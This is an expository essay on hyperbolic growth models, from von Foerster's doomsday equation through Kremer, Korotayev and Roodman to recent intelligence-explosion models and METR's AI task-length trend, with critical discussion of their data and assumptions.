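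The fifteen lists answer the charge that one man chose the events to suit his theory, but they do not remove the compilers' shared tendency to remember the recent past in more detail. Suppose a historian names one event each time the distance from the present halves, say 4,000 years ago, then 2,000, 1,000, 500 and so on. The gap to the next event is always half of the time before the present, which gives a straight line on Kurzweil's scales. A historian with the same habit in 1500 would have found the same line, with the events converging on 1500. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber raised this possibility in 2007, after making a similar list.

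A line of that slope also does not represent exponential growth. The gaps between milestones shrink in proportion to the time remaining, so they add up to a finite total, as the doubling times of a hyperbola do, and the sequence ends on the day the author draws the chart. Kurzweil offered the milestone chart and the computing chart as evidence for one law, but they follow different equations.

### What historians make of the ancestry

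Vinge and Kurzweil traced the idea of the singularity through a few mathematicians and engineers. Historians have given other accounts, mostly of transhumanism, the wish to transform human beings through technology, of which the singularity is only a part. In *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, Taillandier (2021) studies mainly American sources on cryonics, nanotechnology and superintelligence from the 1960s onward. She finds several conflicting ideas of who or what shapes the future: the free individual who uses technology, the market, or a rational calculation of everyone's long-term interests. She sees all of them as part of attempts to rebuild liberalism after the Second World War.

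Vinge thought anyone who extrapolated technology would predict a singularity. If Taillandier is right, though, what people expected from it depended a good deal on their politics. Both accounts may be true, since Vinge was talking about the prediction and Taillandier about the meaning people gave it. Lem's case makes her point plausible, because he also foresaw machines that would surpass scientists, but he worried about how a state would ration research.

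Scholars also dispute when transhumanism began. In *Cosmos-Politanism*, Bell and Taillandier (2024) report that most scholars, and many transhumanists, describe it as a movement that arose after 1945 and drew on cybernetics and artificial intelligence. They trace it to the British scientists J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal in the 1920s. Both were socialists who expected people to use science to control human evolution, and Bernal imagined people replacing most of their bodies with machinery. On their account, cybernetics supplied new tools for an existing ambition, and the movement's centre shifted from British socialism to American liberalism. Their argument is persuasive about the origins of the hope for a post-human future, but it has less bearing on growth curves, which they did not set out to explain.

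Ronald Kline's history *The Cybernetics Moment* (2015) suggests why any inheritance from cybernetics is hard to trace. *A Coming of (Information) Age Story*, in Issues in Science and Technology, summarises the book as showing that cybernetics was at once a research field, a worldview, a buzzword, a fad and a theory of automation. A writer could absorb the worldview from magazines without ever citing a cybernetician. Kline's work on the Dartmouth workshop also shows how closely early artificial intelligence was tied to cybernetics and the study of automata. McCarthy, who organised the workshop, later said he chose the name "artificial intelligence" partly to escape the association with cybernetics and avoid arguing with Wiener.

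Moravec was McCarthy's student, and Solomonoff had spent that summer at Dartmouth. Their field had deliberately separated itself from cybernetics, which may partly explain why they didn't mention Ashby, even though his work was well known to the field's founders. The separation does much less to explain why they left out von Foerster's population equation, which lay outside artificial intelligence altogether.

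## The return of hyperbolic growth models after 1990

Early writers on superhuman machines left out the population equation of 1960, but economists and historians kept using it. They replaced its weakest part, the claim that large populations grow faster because people form coalitions, with the simpler claim that more people have more ideas. Writers on AI later adopted this version and replaced people with software.

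### More people, more ideas

The best-known economic version comes from Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. The influence is on record here, since Kremer cites the doomsday article and follows its way of testing the equation. He remarks that von Foerster and his co-authors were electrical engineers who simply posited that growth rises with population. (Taagepera had already derived much the same result from a loop between people and technology, but Kremer's references don't include him.)

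Kremer's economy produces output from technology A, population p and a fixed amount of land. With land set at 1, output is Ap^α. The exponent α is below 1, because each extra pair of hands on the same land adds less than the one before. Income per person is therefore Ap^(α−1). Two assumptions then produce the hyperbola:

1. Technology limits population. Whenever income is above some basic level, population grows until crowding brings income back down. Holding Ap^(α−1) constant means that p grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as A in percentage terms. If α is two-thirds, a 1 per cent improvement in technology ends up feeding 3 per cent more people.

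2. Population drives technology. Each person has the same small chance of inventing something, however many others there are. The percentage growth rate of A is then gp, where g measures how inventive a person is.

Together they make the percentage growth rate of population gp/(1 − α). Multiplying by p gives

dp/dt = [g/(1 − α)] p²

which is the simple hyperbola, with e = 1.

The second assumption depends on what economists call nonrivalry. Any number of farmers can use the idea of a plough at once, though they can't all use the same plough, and the idea costs the same to invent however many people use it. Everyone in a connected population can therefore benefit from all of its inventions. This also answers the objection that some populous countries have stayed poor. Kremer points out that Belgium is rich because it can use what people elsewhere invented, so the relevant population is everyone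 in contact.

Ideas may also get harder to find, so in one variant each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. The growth rate then rises with roughly the two-thirds power of population. This effect is weaker, but the model still produces a singularity because the exponent is above zero.

Unlike the 1960 equation, Kremer's full model allows population growth to slow. People can't multiply arbitrarily fast, so technology eventually grows faster than population and incomes rise. He assumes that, above a certain income, population growth falls as people get richer, so it slows without famine or a population thermostat. This matches what happened, but a slowdown was easy to forecast in 1993, when the growth rate had been falling for a quarter of a century.

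### A million years of data and four isolated regions

Kremer assembled population estimates going back a million years, starting with 125,000 people. Growth averaged less than 0.001 per cent a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BC, 0.037 per cent from then until AD 1, and 0.073 per cent from AD 1 to 1600. Over the whole series, annual growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people. When he estimated the exponent from the data, he got values between 0.9 and 1.4, depending on which years he included and how he weighted them.

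His more original test used the end of the last ice age. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges and cut several regions off from one another. If these regions started with similar technology and population densities, the larger ones had more people, and so more inventors, and should have been ahead by 1500, just after Columbus restored contact.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Kremer's formula |
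|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| The Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had cities and calendars, Australia had hunter-gatherers with boomerangs, and Tasmania had no boomerangs and had lost the ability to make bone tools. Kremer calculates that if population made no difference, the four regions would have had only a 1 in 24 chance of falling into this order.

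That calculation treats every order as equally likely, which is doubtful. A bigger landmass has more plants and animals to domesticate as well as more inventors. Europe and Asia had wheat, cattle and horses, and Australia had nothing comparable, so the ranking fits either explanation.

The numbers also fit less well than the ranking. To match the first row, Kremer needed a growth constant more than six times as large as the one his world population data suggest. With that constant, the formula makes the population of Europe, Asia and Africa infinite in the 1570s. He admits the calibration needs "heroic assumptions" and suggests several reasons for the mismatch, including poor estimates of the starting population.

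### Korotayev's turning point and Nielsen's objection

The Russian historian Andrey Korotayev and his colleagues extended the loop from population to the whole economy. In their model, the surplus that each person produces above subsistence grows in proportion to population, so the total surplus grows with population squared. Korotayev, in *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Development*, finds that world output from AD 1 to 1973 follows

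G = C/(t₀ − t)²

and would have become infinite on Saturday, 23 July 2005. The correlation with the historical estimates is 0.9993.

The large modern figures dominate that correlation, so it conceals a sixteenfold error for AD 1. The formula gives world output of about $4 billion for that year, but Kremer's estimate of 170 million people, each living at a bare subsistence level of $400 a year, implies $68 billion. The full model closes the gap by adding subsistence output separately.

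Korotayev also answers historians who doubt that the ancient world formed one population. He argues that by the end of the first millennium BC, most people lived in a belt of connected societies from the Atlantic to the Pacific, where ironworking could spread within a few centuries. Tasmania was outside the belt, but its few thousand inhabitants were too few to affect the curve. The shared ploughs, metals and farm animals are good evidence that the societies in the belt were connected. He also argues that the hyperbola itself indicates a connected system, but here he assumes what the historians doubt.

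In a 2018 article for the *Journal of Big History*, Korotayev fitted hyperbolas to two lists of milestones in the history of life and technology. The curves reach infinity in 2029 and 2027. He saw no reason to expect an explosion then, and read the dates as a turning point after which change would slow. Population data support his prediction of a slowdown, but that slowdown began half a century before either date. The milestone lists are weaker evidence, for the same reason that Kurzweil's are.

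Nielsen (2016), in *Interpretations of Hyperbolic Growth*, accepts that population grew hyperbolically but disputes why. He objects that Kremer and Korotayev explain population by technology and technology by population, which is "going in circles and explaining nothing". He argues that procreation is the main force behind population growth, and that the populations of poor countries have grown fast without advanced technology. Since nobody has measured how many people the land could feed, he also doubts that population stayed close to that limit for thousands of years.

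Kremer's model is not circular, because neither of its assumptions includes hyperbolic growth. If technology were fixed, population would settle at a constant level, and if population were fixed, technology would grow exponentially. Growth becomes hyperbolic only when each affects the other. Reproduction alone doesn't explain this pattern, because constant birth and death rates produce exponential growth, whereas the actual growth rate rose. Modern medicine contributed greatly to the rapid population growth of poor countries in the twentieth century.

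Nielsen's doubt about the limit is much stronger, because Kremer's first assumption holds only if population stayed close to that limit through most of history. The main evidence that it did is that the resulting equation fits the data.

### Turning money into researchers

The American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander brought the argument to readers interested in AI with his 2019 essay "1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled". He plotted how long the world economy took to double. The doubling times fell for thousands of years, roughly along a line that pointed to the early 21st century, and then stopped falling around 1960.

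In Alexander's explanation, falling birth rates broke the loop in which more money led to more food, more people and more inventors. Industrial societies instead put their money into machines such as tractors, which can do a farmer's work but can't invent better machines. AI might restore the loop, because a society could again turn money into researchers by buying more computers. On this account, the machines need only be able to do research and be cheap enough to multiply, without being much cleverer than people.

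Alexander's essay credits von Foerster with the whole mechanism, including the idea that each person has some chance of making a discovery. That idea belongs to Kremer's model; the 1960 article discusses coalitions but not inventors. Alexander called parts of his essay very speculative, and its date of 1960 for the end of hyperbolic growth is approximate. But he identified what hyperbolic growth would need to resume, and Solomonoff had put something similar into equations in 1985.

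David Roodman, a researcher at the American funder Open Philanthropy, gave the historical argument a more careful statistical form. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, studied world output from 10,000 BC, when he puts it at $1.6 billion, to 2019, when it was about $74 trillion. His equation is roughly

percentage growth rate = sy^B + δ + random shocks

where y is output, s sets the pace, and δ allows for steady depreciation or for growth from outside the loop. B does the same job as e in the hyperbolic law. In the technical version, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), he estimates B at 0.55, so each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the one before.

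Roodman's model includes random shocks, which stand for events such as plagues and lucky inventions and have effects that carry forward. He ran the model many times from 10,000 BC. In one run output became infinite before 3000 BC, and in others it had not done so by AD 5000. He had hoped that randomness would make infinite output avoidable, but it didn't. Starting from 2019, the model gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output, with a margin of 16 years either way, and a chance of only 1 in 10^69 that it never happens.

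Those odds hold only if the model is right, and Roodman's own checks cast doubt on it. Growth was faster in the nineteenth century than the model predicted from earlier history, and it has been slower than predicted since 1990. A smooth curve with his exponent and singularity date implies growth of 6.5 per cent in 2019. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing by 3.7 per cent a year.

Roodman takes the infinity as a sign of instability, not as a forecast. Economists usually get steady growth by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model. Roodman instead lets society invest in technology as it does in everything else. In his example, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output, and every unit of output adds one unit to each. The inputs and technology all double to 2, and output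 rises to 4. In the next generation they all rise from 2 to 6, and output reaches 36. If technology stayed at 1, output would only double each generation.

When Roodman added natural resources that the economy uses up, the model's explosive growth turned into a collapse. Forrester and the Meadows team had reached a similar result by starting with limits and leaving out technology.

### A hyperbola or a few jumps?

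Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, thinks the historical case for hyperbolic growth is mostly an illusion. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), he reports that Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He finds that a one-off jump around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as ten thousand years of steady acceleration.

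In Kremer's tables, the acceleration of population growth before 1500 depends on the estimate for AD 1. His main source gives 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. Growth then averages 0.037 per cent a year before AD 1 and 0.061 per cent after it. If the figure for AD 1 were 255 million, growth would average 0.042 per cent before and 0.034 per cent after, and the acceleration would disappear. Another estimate in his appendix puts the AD 1 population even higher, at 300 million. His sources' estimates for 4000 BC range from 7 million to 86.5 million.

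In a comment on Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano conceded that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too poor to show acceleration. But he argued that a model with a few separate exponentials needs more adjustable numbers than a hyperbola, and that it fits badly after 1500, the one period with decent data, when growth kept speeding up. This is a fair defence of acceleration since 1500, but it can't show that the same law held for the previous ten thousand years.

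Roodman replies that Garfinkel mostly tests whether the growth rate is proportional to size, which means an exponent of 1, but any exponent above zero gives a singularity. He also accepts that growth may have come in jumps, but doubts that this makes the future any calmer. The economist Robin Hanson had modelled history as a series of exponential eras, each much faster than the last, and suggested that in the next one the economy might double in days. If such eras kept coming at ever shorter intervals, the series would also end in a singularity. That extrapolation is even less secure than the hyperbola, because it rests on only two or three past jumps.

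### Replacing the population term

Recent models of automated research don't need ancient data, because they start the loop again with different inventors. Most use an equation from the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is now just a constant that sets the pace. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers add, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. With L fixed, the percentage growth rate falls as A rises, so the model can't sustain exponential growth, let alone produce a singularity.

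*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains the step that brings the hyperbola back. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AI systems do all the research. The number of researchers is then the amount of computing power, C, multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it: L = CA. Substituting this gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With C held constant, this is the 1960 equation with software efficiency A in place of population N and λ − β in place of the exponent 1/k. More efficient software lets the same computers run more artificial researchers, much as better farming let the same land support more people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls efficiency gains "population growth for AI labor". It adds that unless the systems also become able to do more kinds of research, the remaining human work becomes the bottleneck and progress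 slows.

In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) begin with the doomsday article and note that hyperbolic growth has returned as a hypothesis about software. They take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from a September 2026 working paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, and these values give an exponent of 0.39.

| Model | What grows | Exponent e | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
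| 1960 | Population | 1.01 | Late 2026 |
| 1993 | Population | About 1 | None given |
| 2020 | World output | 0.55 | 2047 (median) |
| 2026 | AI software | 0.39 | About 17 months after the start |

The last row starts with AI doing all the research and software quality growing at a rate equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months. Li and colleagues present it as an illustration, not a forecast.

This equation has a singularity only if λ is larger than β. Jones assumed that λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. Lowering λ from 1.40 to 1 while keeping β at 1.01 makes the exponent slightly negative, which removes the singularity. For the American economy as a whole, Roodman cites an estimate of about 3 for β. The argument therefore holds only if improvements in software are much easier to find than improvements in technology generally. That may be true, but the models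 assume it, and it is the main thing to measure.

Delays matter in these models, as they did in Good's sequence of machines. Li and colleagues prove that any fixed delay between an improvement and its use prevents growth from becoming infinite in finite time, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* reaches the same conclusion about the time it takes to complete one improvement loop. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes rapid growth in AI research effort and calculates that, even without a singularity, technology could improve about fiftyfold in a decade, equivalent to more than 300 years of progress at the usual pace.

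An observer might not recognise such a hyperbola in time. Li and colleagues model progress as separate improvements that arrive at random. If each improvement raises software quality by 1 per cent, an observer who sees them all can tell acceleration from steady growth after about 130 improvements. This takes six or seven months and leaves ten months on average before the singularity. If each improvement doubles the quality, the observer needs over seventeen months on average, which leaves less than two.

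### METR's curve

The best-known trend curve in AI today is still an exponential. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that these systems can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the number of hours a skilled person would need. In November 2026 it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year and a thousandfold in three years, but never becomes infinite.

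If each doubling instead took 10 per cent less time than the last, starting from 3.6 months, the curve would reach infinity in three years. But after the first year it would be only about 40 per cent above the exponential curve, and the margins of error on METR's published figures have often been wider than that. The curve also measures only what AI systems can do, so even a clear upward bend would not show that they were speeding up the development of better ones.
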